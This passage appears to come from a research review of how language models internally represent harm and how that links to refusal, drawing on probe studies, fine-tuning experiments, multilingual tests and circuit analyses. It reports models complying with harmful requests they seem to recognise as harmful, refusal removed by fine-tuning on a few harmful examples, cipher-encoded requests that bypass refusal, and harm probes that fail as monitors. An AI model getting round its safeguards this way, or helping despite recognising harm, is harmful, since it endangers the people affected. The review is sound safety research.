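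String matching can also flag replies that aren't refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that its patterns agreed with human judgement on 80% of 200 replies and overcounted refusals overall. In an extreme case from *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), keywords flagged 7,532 replies to harmless requests, but a closer audit estimated about 138 refusals. Most of the false flags came from a defence that made models write out a fixed rationale containing the keywords. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, only 17 of 39 supposed refusals of persuasive requests were real, because models often apologised and then gave partial help. When compliance is counted as refusal, the gap looks smaller than it is.

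The phrase list in that audit came from Latent Guard, so the groups of "answered" harmful requests in Zhao's work probably contain some refusals that the list missed. This problem affects Karne's results much less, because AI judges sorted those replies into complied, refused and deflected, and two people confirmed that the labels were accurate. Models therefore do give harmful help on requests with raised harm readings, but studies that rely on phrase lists don't reliably measure how often this happens.

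The sceptical case also leaves open how much of the gain comes from label errors. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies that string matching had classed as answers but the template reading had flagged. Two were refusals, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright, including one in which Llama-3-8B wrote a false news report about an imminent earthquake in Tokyo. At least some of the gain therefore comes from genuine compliance, but 12 openings are too few to estimate how much.

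### What probes learn from their training data

Results from the start of a model's training are striking evidence that a probe can succeed when the model has made no judgement about harm. Maruyama and Pace, in a report posted on LessWrong, computed harm directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, by contrasting harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The directions already separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.9 when the network was near its random starting state and had learned almost nothing about language. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, and the two datasets use different words. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with other vocabulary, the early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8.

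Accuracy rose again later in training, even on the rewritten prompts, so the finished model's directions capture something the random network lacked. AUROC on the original prompts could not show this difference because it was near its ceiling throughout.

Probes on finished models can mislead in the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources. But one probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Its harmful training examples came from a collection of forbidden questions, and its harmless ones came from Alpaca, which is mostly commands. HarmBench is also mostly commands, so the probe may just have learned to tell questions from commands.

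One test of this explanation used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful prompts while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on the originals still flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset in Llama-3.1-8B. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless prompts, the probe flagged only 4%. The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's harmless requests, such as one about killing a Python process, which suggests that they react to single words as well as to phrasing. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the words that most strongly triggered probes for specific harms included "say" and "top".

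Training on more varied data makes the failures milder. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, trained probes on all but one and tested them on the one left out. Probes reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the request's last token had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary testing, where every dataset contributes to both training and test. Across four models the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by identifying the source, without assessing the prompt. A classifier trained on the activations identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.

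Fomin also broke the activations into simpler features. Of the features the probes relied on most, 28% to 44% were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data. But these shortcuts don't seem to account for the whole drop, and standard methods for removing them didn't close the gap. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the exercise with 29 datasets and found that accuracy depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the probe's design. It attributes this to probes learning a mixture of intent and surface features, in proportions that depend on the training data.

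### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A harder test is to compare harmful requests with legitimate ones that are similar in topic and form. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on standard datasets and applied them to 70 such pairs. Across five models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the standard data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. (An earlier version of the paper, which Mishra and colleagues cite, gave 0.59 to 0.69.) At the thresholds set on the standard data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of the 70 in Llama-3.1-8B.

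These readings were much better at detecting dangerous subjects than dangerous requests. The harmful request in each pair still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, but scores varied so much from topic to topic that no single threshold worked well.

The choice of harmless prompts also matters for claims about other languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) trained probes on English prompts and applied them to translations. In Amharic, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.977 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and 0.561, close to chance, when they came from XSTest. Poor translation probably explains part of the Amharic result, but it can't easily explain why Telugu lost 0.208 while Vietnamese, with translations of similar quality, lost 0.019. Earlier work had used easy harmless prompts to argue that models recognise harm in such languages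 but fail to refuse. The harder prompts provide much less evidence of that recognition.

In English the same probes stayed at 0.997 on XSTest, which counts in their favour, but the score is inflated. XSTest contains groups of 25 prompts built on the same pattern, and the probes were trained on prompts from the same groups they were tested on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) held out whole groups together with their harmful counterparts, and its probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 in four other models. The best classifier given only the text scored 0.73, well below the probes.

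On OR-Bench, another benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the probes' advantage over the text shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. They flagged 29% to 42% of its harmless requests but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos trained these probes on base models, before any chat or safety training, so they can't have been reading a trained plan to refuse. But it is also hard to call what they read a judgement that the request deserves refusal.

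In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings depend on the rule that defines a violation. They gave detectors a written rule and a case to check against it, for instance a rule that companies must delete personal data within 90 days and a company that kept it for 400. Removing the rule or replacing it with an unrelated one left accuracy unchanged, both for a direction in the activations and for separate safety classifiers. Across 11 unfamiliar datasets, the direction and a word-count classifier both averaged 0.728. On the rule-checking dataset, where the text gives fewer clues, the direction scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier scored 0.523. The direction seems to reflect a general impression that something is wrong in the case, which goes beyond vocabulary but doesn't involve applying a rule.

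### What wording does not explain

"Wording" is too narrow a term for what the better probes detect. The classifier that tied with them in the work by Mishra and colleagues uses sentence embeddings, which give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The tie means that the probes found little information about harm that is specific to the monitored model. The model could still be assessing harm rather than just matching keywords, even if it does so only as well as a good text classifier. The tie is therefore a stronger argument against using probes as monitors than against the claim that models represent harm.

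Word-count classifiers are the better test of keyword matching, and they usually do worse than activation probes. On Schwarz's pairs, classifiers trained on words or character sequences from the standard data fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, well below the activation readings. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, they reached at least 0.980 on pairs they hadn't seen, so the activations contain the distinction that the first readings missed. A probe may therefore fail only because it learned the wrong thing from its examples. But word-count classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, so most of this distinction was also available from the text.

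Mishra and colleagues found that activations had one clear advantage over embeddings, on persuasive requests. These cases matter most because the models refused only about 5% of them. A linear probe at the request's last token had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier trained on the same 2,000 examples of each kind, and it did better in all 15 models. This is hard to explain if the activations only summarise the text as an embedding does. But at the same false alarm rate as the models' own refusals, the best reading at this position caught only about 26% of persuasive requests.

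The probes also did well on harmless requests that sound alarming. The researchers set the threshold so that a probe flagged no more of these than the model refused. At the request's last token, the linear probe then caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model refused, while a classifier on sentence embeddings caught 3 points more. The training data included similar alarming but harmless requests, which helps explain the probe's success, but the embedding classifier had the same examples and didn't learn to discount the alarming words.

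The linear probe had learned to allow for innocent uses of violent words, but not for harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of these requests, while the models refused 4%. One of them was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, wrapped in a fictitious system upgrade.

Simple probes may also understate what a model can represent. Mishra and colleagues tested only two token positions and fairly simple classifiers, so they could have missed a judgement spread over many tokens. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the request that told the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUROC points. Telling Llama or Gemma to sort requests into classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well as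 naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures true harmfulness. Their result also doesn't rule out the sceptical view, because the distinction may be less clear when the model is simply answering than when it is told to classify.

Steering can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, which comparing detectors can't. In Zhao's reply-inversion task, steering along the harm direction pushed the model's answer the opposite way from a refusal. There is no obvious reason why a direction that merely tracked alarming words would have that effect.

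## When compliance rises, does the harm signal fall?

A model that refuses a request may answer it after further training, in another language, under a different system prompt or with a picture attached. The four views make different predictions about the readings when this happens:

| View | Harm reading at the request's last token | Reading at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal are separate signals | Stays high | Falls |
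| The harm signal is too weak | Falls | Falls |
| Refusal is overridden during the reply | Stays high | Stays high |
| The probes read wording | Changes only if the wording does | Falls, because it follows the plan to refuse |

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Cao and colleagues ran the largest test of these predictions in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 altered versions. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain general or coding instructions. The other two are GSM8K, which contains maths word problems, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. They trained each version on 1,600 examples. For 120 versions they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and for the other 18 they trained all the weights.

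Two AI judges labelled each version's replies to 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues count as weakened refusal. The most compliant version answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. The instruction datasets caused most of the rise in compliance. The maths and medicine datasets mostly left refusal intact, but GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

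The frozen probes still ranked nearly every harmful request above every harmless one, so AUROC could not show much. Cao and colleagues instead compared the sensitivity $d'$ of the frozen probe's scores with its value in the original model:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the groups as well as it did before the training. Each version's figure is a median over its deeper layers, and the table gives medians across versions.

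| What the probe reads | Position | Refusal held | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Request's last token | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harm | Template's last token | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harm, requests from other sources | Request's last token | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Harm, requests from other sources | Template's last token | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Length of the request | Request's last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length of the request | Template's last token | 0.72 | 0.58 |

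On the main set of requests, retention at the request's last token lay between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including the one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. It was almost unrelated to the rise in compliance (rank correlation 0.16). At the template's last token, retention tended to be lower in versions where compliance rose more (rank correlation −0.87). In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention there than every version whose refusal held. OLMo-2-13B after training on GSM8K had the lowest retention of any LoRA version, at 0.20 to 0.23, although the same maths problems barely affected refusal in the other models. Retention at the template's last token therefore followed the change in refusal, whatever the training data.

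The separate-signals view predicts this result, which extends the finding by Zhao and colleagues that training on harmful answers hardly changes harm scores. The result is evidence against a weaker harm signal being the main cause of these failures. An override during the reply is also a poor explanation, because the reading drops before the model produces its first word.

In the versions with weakened refusal, the activations at the request's last token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request. But the two groups stayed as far apart as before along the direction that the probe measures.

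At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The original threshold then missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. The requests that a version answered had moved furthest. On the 0-to-1 scale from the email-scraping example, the answered requests were at 0.39 and the refused ones at 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95.

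The original model's scores give little support to one possible defense of the weak-signal view, that fine-tuning raises the threshold for refusing and so lets through the requests that already had the lowest scores. Most of the requests that got through were not borderline cases for the original model. In predicting which harmful requests the fine-tuned version would answer, the original model's scores at the template's last token had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68, depending on the model, while the fine-tuned version's own scores had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96.

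The reading also changes early in training. After 25 of the 200 steps, the LoRA versions whose refusal eventually weakened already had a median retention of 0.50 at the template's last token, close to their final 0.45. Compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the change at that token caused the compliance, but Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to test this, and they make no causal claim.

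### Why a constant reading doesn't rule out wording

Fine-tuning trains a model to produce answers, so some change at the template's last token is likely whether or not refusal weakens. To measure this change, Cao and colleagues trained a control probe to tell whether a request was longer than the median for its group (harmful or harmless). The probe's retention at that token fell even in versions whose refusal didn't weaken. Retention of the harm reading was higher than that of the length reading in those versions, but much lower than that of the length reading in versions with weakened refusal. General change at that position therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of the harm reading.

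At the request's last token, the same control is less helpful to the separate-signals view. The reading for text length, which has nothing to do with harm, survived fine-tuning about as well as the harm reading did. The requests were identical before and after fine-tuning, so a probe that detected only alarming vocabulary would have given the same steady result, provided the model still represented the words in much the same way. Retention near 1 therefore can't refute the wording view.

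The choice of requests makes this a practical worry. Cao and colleagues took most of their harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier based on how often each word appears separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. Cao and colleagues also checked 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of words and found the same contrast between the two positions, but matching length doesn't control for vocabulary.

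The results were less clear for requests from sources not used to train the probes. Even in the original models, the probes were weaker on these requests, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96 for distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones and 0.67 to 0.93 for distinguishing them from harmless ones written to sound harmful. Where refusal had weakened, retention at the request's last token fell to 0.84. The harm signal may therefore weaken somewhat, though the loss at the template's last token was much larger.

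In the original models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the unfamiliar harmless ones that sound harmful, much as a model that refuses too readily would. At the request's last token, it flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the harmless ones. Fine-tuning would not disable a monitor at this second position, but with its old threshold the monitor could miss half or more of the harmful requests that differ in style from its training examples.

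### A few harmful examples

To weaken refusal directly, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. With 100 examples, the models' refusal rates on AdvBench fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. The researchers then applied frozen probes at the end of the prompt, at four depths in each model and for three training runs, which gave 72 measurements. Their harmful and harmless test prompts came from the same dataset, so differences between sources could help the probes less than in Cao's main test.

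The harm scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones well, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. In 67 of the 72 cases, the AUROC was higher than that of a word-count classifier, which scored about 0.84. But in most cases the original threshold no longer separated the two kinds of request well. Its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 cases, where guessing would give 50%. The threshold was less accurate the further the average score had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Such a shift does not affect AUROC.

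This suggests moving the threshold. Lee and colleagues reset it using only harmless prompts, so that the probe flagged about 5% of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts used in neither the probe's training nor the attack, average accuracy across the two groups rose from 60.2% to 71.3%. The reset helped in most cases but made some worse, and changing the probe's threshold doesn't make the model refuse.

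Whether the ranking or the threshold matters more depends on how the rest of the network uses the signal. If later layers respond only when the signal passes a fixed level, a general shift towards the harmless side would stop refusals even with the ranking intact, much as the weak-signal view proposes. But these probes read the end of the prompt, where Cao and colleagues also found good ranking with a failing threshold. The result is not evidence about the harm reading at the request's last token, where the separate-signals view predicts stability.

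Results from base models limit what we can conclude from the ranking. In three base models with no safety training, newly trained probes separated the same prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat versions. Most of the surviving separation therefore comes from pretraining. Training on a few harmful examples could undo whatever safety training added, and a probe could still score well.

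Lee and colleagues also found that the attacked models could still refuse when they replaced the models' activations at one layer with those of the original models, run on the same text. When they did this at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the attacked model refused 77% to 91% of harmful requests, so its later layers could evidently still produce a refusal. But they replaced the activations for the whole prompt and every token of the reply, which restored everything the original model had computed up to that layer, not just its representation of harm.

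### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes its wording but keeps its aim. If the harm reading falls after translation, either the weak-signal view or the wording view could explain the drop.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Spanish, but only 43.9% in rare ones such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused few harmless requests in any language group. A harm direction computed from the ten common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harm but often fail to act on it.

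Harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower along the harm direction on average, which also fits the weak-signal view. Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction to bring refusals of these requests to their peak. But the direction may not represent harm alone. They computed it at the prompt's final token, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and below 15% in the other two models. By that test it is also a refusal direction, so the lower scores also fit the separate-signals view, which predicts that the refusal signal falls when a model stops refusing.

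Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated the harm and refusal signals more carefully. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, on 100 harmful requests and 100 closely matched harmless ones. They computed a harm direction from the input in each of six languages, and a refusal direction from the point where the model reaches its verdict. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for the Indian languages had cosines of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with the English harm direction. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages doesn't come from a failure to detect harm.

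Although the languages share a harm direction, the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages than in English. The average harmful and harmless requests were 37.4 units apart in English and 22 to 25 units apart in the Indian languages, or about 60% to 67% as far. Probes were also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan treat these differences as an early advantage for English that may foreshadow the gap in refusals.

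Strengthening the harm signal by adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size turned about 13% of the answers into refusals. A stronger harm signal can therefore produce refusals in these languages, as the weak-signal view predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that a weak signal caused the model to comply originally, because a large enough increase might also overcome a poor link between harm and refusal.

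Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts that were plainly innocent. In reply, Balani and Panda designed their test with harmless prompts that sound harmful. With these harder prompts, the probes' AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B fell by an average of 0.017 in common languages and 0.276 in rare ones. In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, it fell by 0.008 and 0.251. Balani and Panda point out that researchers can recover some refusals by resetting a threshold even when only a weak signal remains, so recovering refusals this way doesn't show that the representation is intact.

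One possible cause is that the models split words from rare languages into many more tokens. For each word of the English original, Qwen2.5-7B used about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. Accuracy tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens per word, but it fell little in Hindi, even though Hindi needed about as many as Amharic. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training data.

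*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the representations behind safe behaviour in English. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, the directions are closely aligned, perhaps because its developers built it for these languages. Translation therefore supports the weak-signal view much better than fine-tuning does, because refusals and the harm reading fall together, though the models may also understand these languages less well.

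### System prompts and blank images

Researchers can also study the question using only refusals, by testing whether a change in the prompt moves the criterion $c$ or the sensitivity $d'$.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* describes such a test on 13 models. Each system prompt set one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, at one of three levels of detail. Of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained, the priority accounted for 28.6% in the criterion but only 8.0% in sensitivity. More detailed prompts made the models refuse more readily but had no clear effect on sensitivity. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering.

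This is consistent with a harm signal that stays the same while the threshold for refusing changes, but refusal counts can't establish that. If a system prompt lowered the harm readings of all requests by the same amount, the model would refuse fewer requests of both kinds and $d'$ would stay the same, just as if the threshold had risen. A system prompt also comes before the request, so it can alter every activation at the request's tokens. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm. There is even less evidence on the three commercial models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because they answered only 28 to 30 of the requests for each prompt.

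A blank picture is a cleaner test because the user can attach it after the request. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 17 vision-language models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The picture clearly moved the criterion in 17 settings, making models stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning on became more permissive, refusing 71.0% of harmful requests instead of 90.7%. Its refusals of harmless requests that sound risky fell proportionally more, from 22.9% to 3.0%, so its sensitivity rose even though it answered more harmful requests.

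Pictures changed the criterion more than sensitivity in 16 of the 22 settings. But sensitivity also changed clearly in 11 of the 22, falling in eight and rising in three, so the general claim that pictures move only the criterion needs some qualification.

When the picture follows the request, it can't change the activations at the request's tokens, for the same reason that a prefill can't. The picture still clearly moved the criterion in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. Compliance can therefore rise or fall with no change in the harm reading at the request's last token, although the picture could still weaken the harm signal at a later position.

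The refusal reading at the end of the input changed with the picture in three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues examined. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the reading accounted for 56% of the extra refusals of harmless requests. In Kimi-VL, the reading didn't change, although the model refused 19 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The picture comes after the request in Kimi-VL, so neither reading before the reply changed in line with the refusals. This result is closest to the override view's prediction, except that the model became stricter.

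An experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B is evidence that the activation at the end of the input affects whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues averaged the change that the picture makes in this activation and added it to requests without a picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests, about half of the picture's own effect, while a random change of the same size gave 39. They make no claim about whether the picture changes the model's judgement of harm. Because the request's wording stays the same, the unchanged reading at the request isn't evidence against the wording view, and the same is true of the fine-tuning result.

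### Stated judgements

It seems simpler to ask a model whether something is harmful and then see whether it helps. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models this way on 140 scenarios in seven areas. For each scenario, one prompt asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and another, in a separate conversation, asked for help causing it. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a pair of replies as "hypocrisy" when the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance.

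| Area | Replies that gave harmful help | Cases where the model identified the harm but helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

Much of the difference in how often models act against their own judgement, from 4% to 79%, follows from how often they help at all. In every area the gap is somewhat smaller than the share of harmful replies, and the two rise together. The figures also depend on AI judges, without human checks. The main judge, Gemma 3 27B, was one of the five models tested, but a second judge from another family agreed closely with it on which replies gave harmful help.

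Bugaud recorded the model's stated judgement but measured no activations, so the result doesn't show whether the model internally represented the request as harmful. The prompt that elicited the judgement also stated that there was a harm to find. A model can list the civil liberties problems with a surveillance system when asked, and still represent a request to design one as an ordinary engineering task. Its harm reading on the design request could be high, as the separate-signals view predicts, or low.

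The wording of the requests for help makes a low harm reading plausible. By Bugaud's count, 47% of them used engineering terms such as "architecture" or "pipeline", and in 81% the user claimed a role such as manager or official. Requests about surveillance and scientific fraud often did both, while those about trafficking and the other three criminal areas mostly named the crime. Karne found that indirect wording lowers the harm reading in Gemma-4-31B, so these models may have helped most with surveillance because those requests sounded least harmful. Probes on both versions of each scenario could test this, and Bugaud lists such measurements as future work.

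## Which parts of the model turn recognised harm into refusal?

Adding a harm direction to a model's activations can make it refuse, so a harm representation can cause refusal. But in steering experiments the researcher chooses where to add the direction and how strongly, and even then the model may still comply. In Kwon's tests, for example, adding the direction during the reply after a prefill restored fewer than half of the refusals. These experiments don't show how harm represented at the end of a request normally affects the first words of the reply, or where that process fails when the model complies.

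Probes can't identify which parts of a model turn recognised harm into refusal, because they also detect harm in parts that don't control refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives an example from Falcon-Mamba, a language model that carries information between tokens without attention. A probe could read harm from the model's "step size", which governs how each new token updates its memory, but the step size did not control refusal. To find the parts that do, researchers have to change one component at a time and measure the effect on refusal.

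### Swapping activations between prompts

In activation interchange, a researcher takes two prompts that match in form but should get different responses, such as the earlier pair about embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. While the model processes one prompt, the researcher replaces a single component's activation with that component's activation from the other prompt. If the model's response shifts towards the one it gives to the other prompt, the component carried information that helps determine the response. In a knockout, the researcher sets the component's output to zero and measures the effect on later parts of the network.

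Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used both methods on attention heads. For each pair, Frank took the opening of the answer that the model gives to the control prompt and measured how improbable the model finds that opening, written $\ell$. It is higher after the sensitive prompt $s$ than after the control prompt $c$. For a head $h$,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h\leftarrow c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,h\leftarrow s)-\ell(c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}$$

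where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head's activation comes from the control prompt, and each difference is an average over all pairs. Necessity is the share of the gap that closes when the head behaves as it would on the control prompt. Sufficiency is the share that opens on the control prompt when the head behaves as it would on the sensitive one. A head with both could help to start a refusal, while a head with necessity alone could only strengthen a refusal that has already begun.

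### A trigger head and later amplifiers

In three small models, Frank found a mid-layer head that scored on both measures, which he calls the gate. Later heads, which he calls amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal. Knocking out the gate weakened most of the later heads that he tested:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
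| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The position and attention pattern of Qwen's gate make its role plausible. It sits just after the layers where a probe can first detect sensitive content, and it attends to the sensitive word in the prompt, or to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens. The gate contributes little directly to the final scores for refusal words, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads on that measure, so a search for the heads with the largest direct contribution would miss it.

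But every percentage in the table is small, so no single head accounts for much of the difference between the two responses. In a check on 20 pairs, knocking out Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most influential of those. Frank also found Qwen's gate using questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as one about Tiananmen Square paired with one about the Berlin Wall. Qwen refused only 9 of these 120 questions, so this result is weak evidence about harmful requests.

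The gate has even less effect on what models write. Frank disabled heads in Phi-4-mini and had two people label 33 replies to harmful requests per condition, without knowing which heads were off. The unaltered model refused all 33 requests. It still refused 32 with the gate disabled and 30 with five heads in the gate's layer disabled. Disabling ten heads across several layers cut refusals to 8. Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests after a broader intervention. So when a model answers a request it represents as harmful, whatever stops the refusal probably affects many heads rather than one.

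Frank also reports that the response depends on more than whether one score passes a threshold. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, the same keyword gave different detection scores in different contexts, and a few prompts got responses that their scores alone would not predict. In a larger test, Frank strengthened the sensitivity direction while Qwen answered political questions. At the highest strength, Qwen refused 75% of questions modelled on the Xinjiang questions but none of those modelled on the Hong Kong questions. This is evidence against a simple version of the weak-signal view, in which the model refuses any request whose reading is high enough. But each topic had only eight questions, and AI judges labelled the replies.

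A separate experiment does support the weak-signal view. Frank taught the models a letter-substitution cipher in the prompt and gave them encoded requests, which they mostly treated as puzzles to decode. The harm reading fell by 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma, and swapping the gate's activation then had almost no effect. When Frank gave Phi's gate the activation it had produced on the unencoded request, Phi refused 58 of 120 encoded requests instead of none, by an automated count. The same change had no effect in Qwen, which rarely refused even the unencoded requests.

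In Phi, the reading for encoded requests rose above the harmless level again in layers 24 to 29, after the gate in layer 13. This signal may have appeared too late for the gate to use, even though a probe on those layers would suggest that Phi had represented the harm and complied anyway. Frank cautions that the late rise could also come from processing the cipher rather than understanding the request.

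### From attention to the words of a refusal

Attention heads are only part of the route. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared attention and MLPs across 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They first measured how well a probe on each layer's attention or MLP output separates harmful from harmless requests. They then measured how much adding that output to the residual stream favours refusal words over words of compliance. For an activation $h$, the score is

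$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are lists of refusal and compliance tokens, and $z$ is the score that the model's final step would give each token if it were applied to $h$ directly. The change in this score across a component, compared between harmful and harmless requests, shows how much the component pushes towards refusing harmful requests in particular.

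Attention outputs separated the two kinds of request better than MLP outputs did in all 36 models, mostly in the early layers. Late MLPs contributed most of the push towards refusal words, and in every chat model MLPs contributed more than attention. Post-training strengthened the MLPs' push in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, but didn't consistently improve the detection of harm. It also moved the push to later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive push in base models and 64% in chat models.

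Weng and colleagues tested whether the two stages are connected. Changing the early attention outputs shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. Restoring later attention outputs removed less. This supports the idea that attention detects harm and the later MLPs turn that signal into refusal words. It also fits the separate-signals view, since the base model already recognises harm and chat training seems to teach it to use that signal. The measure probably favours late layers, though, because the model's final step is suited to their activations.

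The timing is harder to interpret in reasoning models. In six Qwen models, harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs only weakly promoted refusal words until the answer began. The outcome could still have been determined earlier, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that an early sentence of the reasoning often determines whether a model will refuse. The weak promotion may only reflect that refusal words are seldom needed before the answer.

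*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) instead reports that MLPs push along the refusal direction for harmful and harmless requests alike, while certain attention heads push along it only for harmful ones. Both papers could be right, because one measures refusal with a direction in the activations and the other with a list of words. Attention might move harmful requests along the refusal direction, and late MLPs might then turn that difference into words.

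Attention can also work against refusal. Kompella and Mahajan traced the refusal words in Sarvam-30B to its last layer, where the block that replaces the usual MLP pushes towards refusal and attention pushes against it with nearly equal force. When they halved that layer's attention output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless ones. Editing or disabling a few of the responsible heads had no effect, but many replies in those tests ended before the model had committed to an answer.

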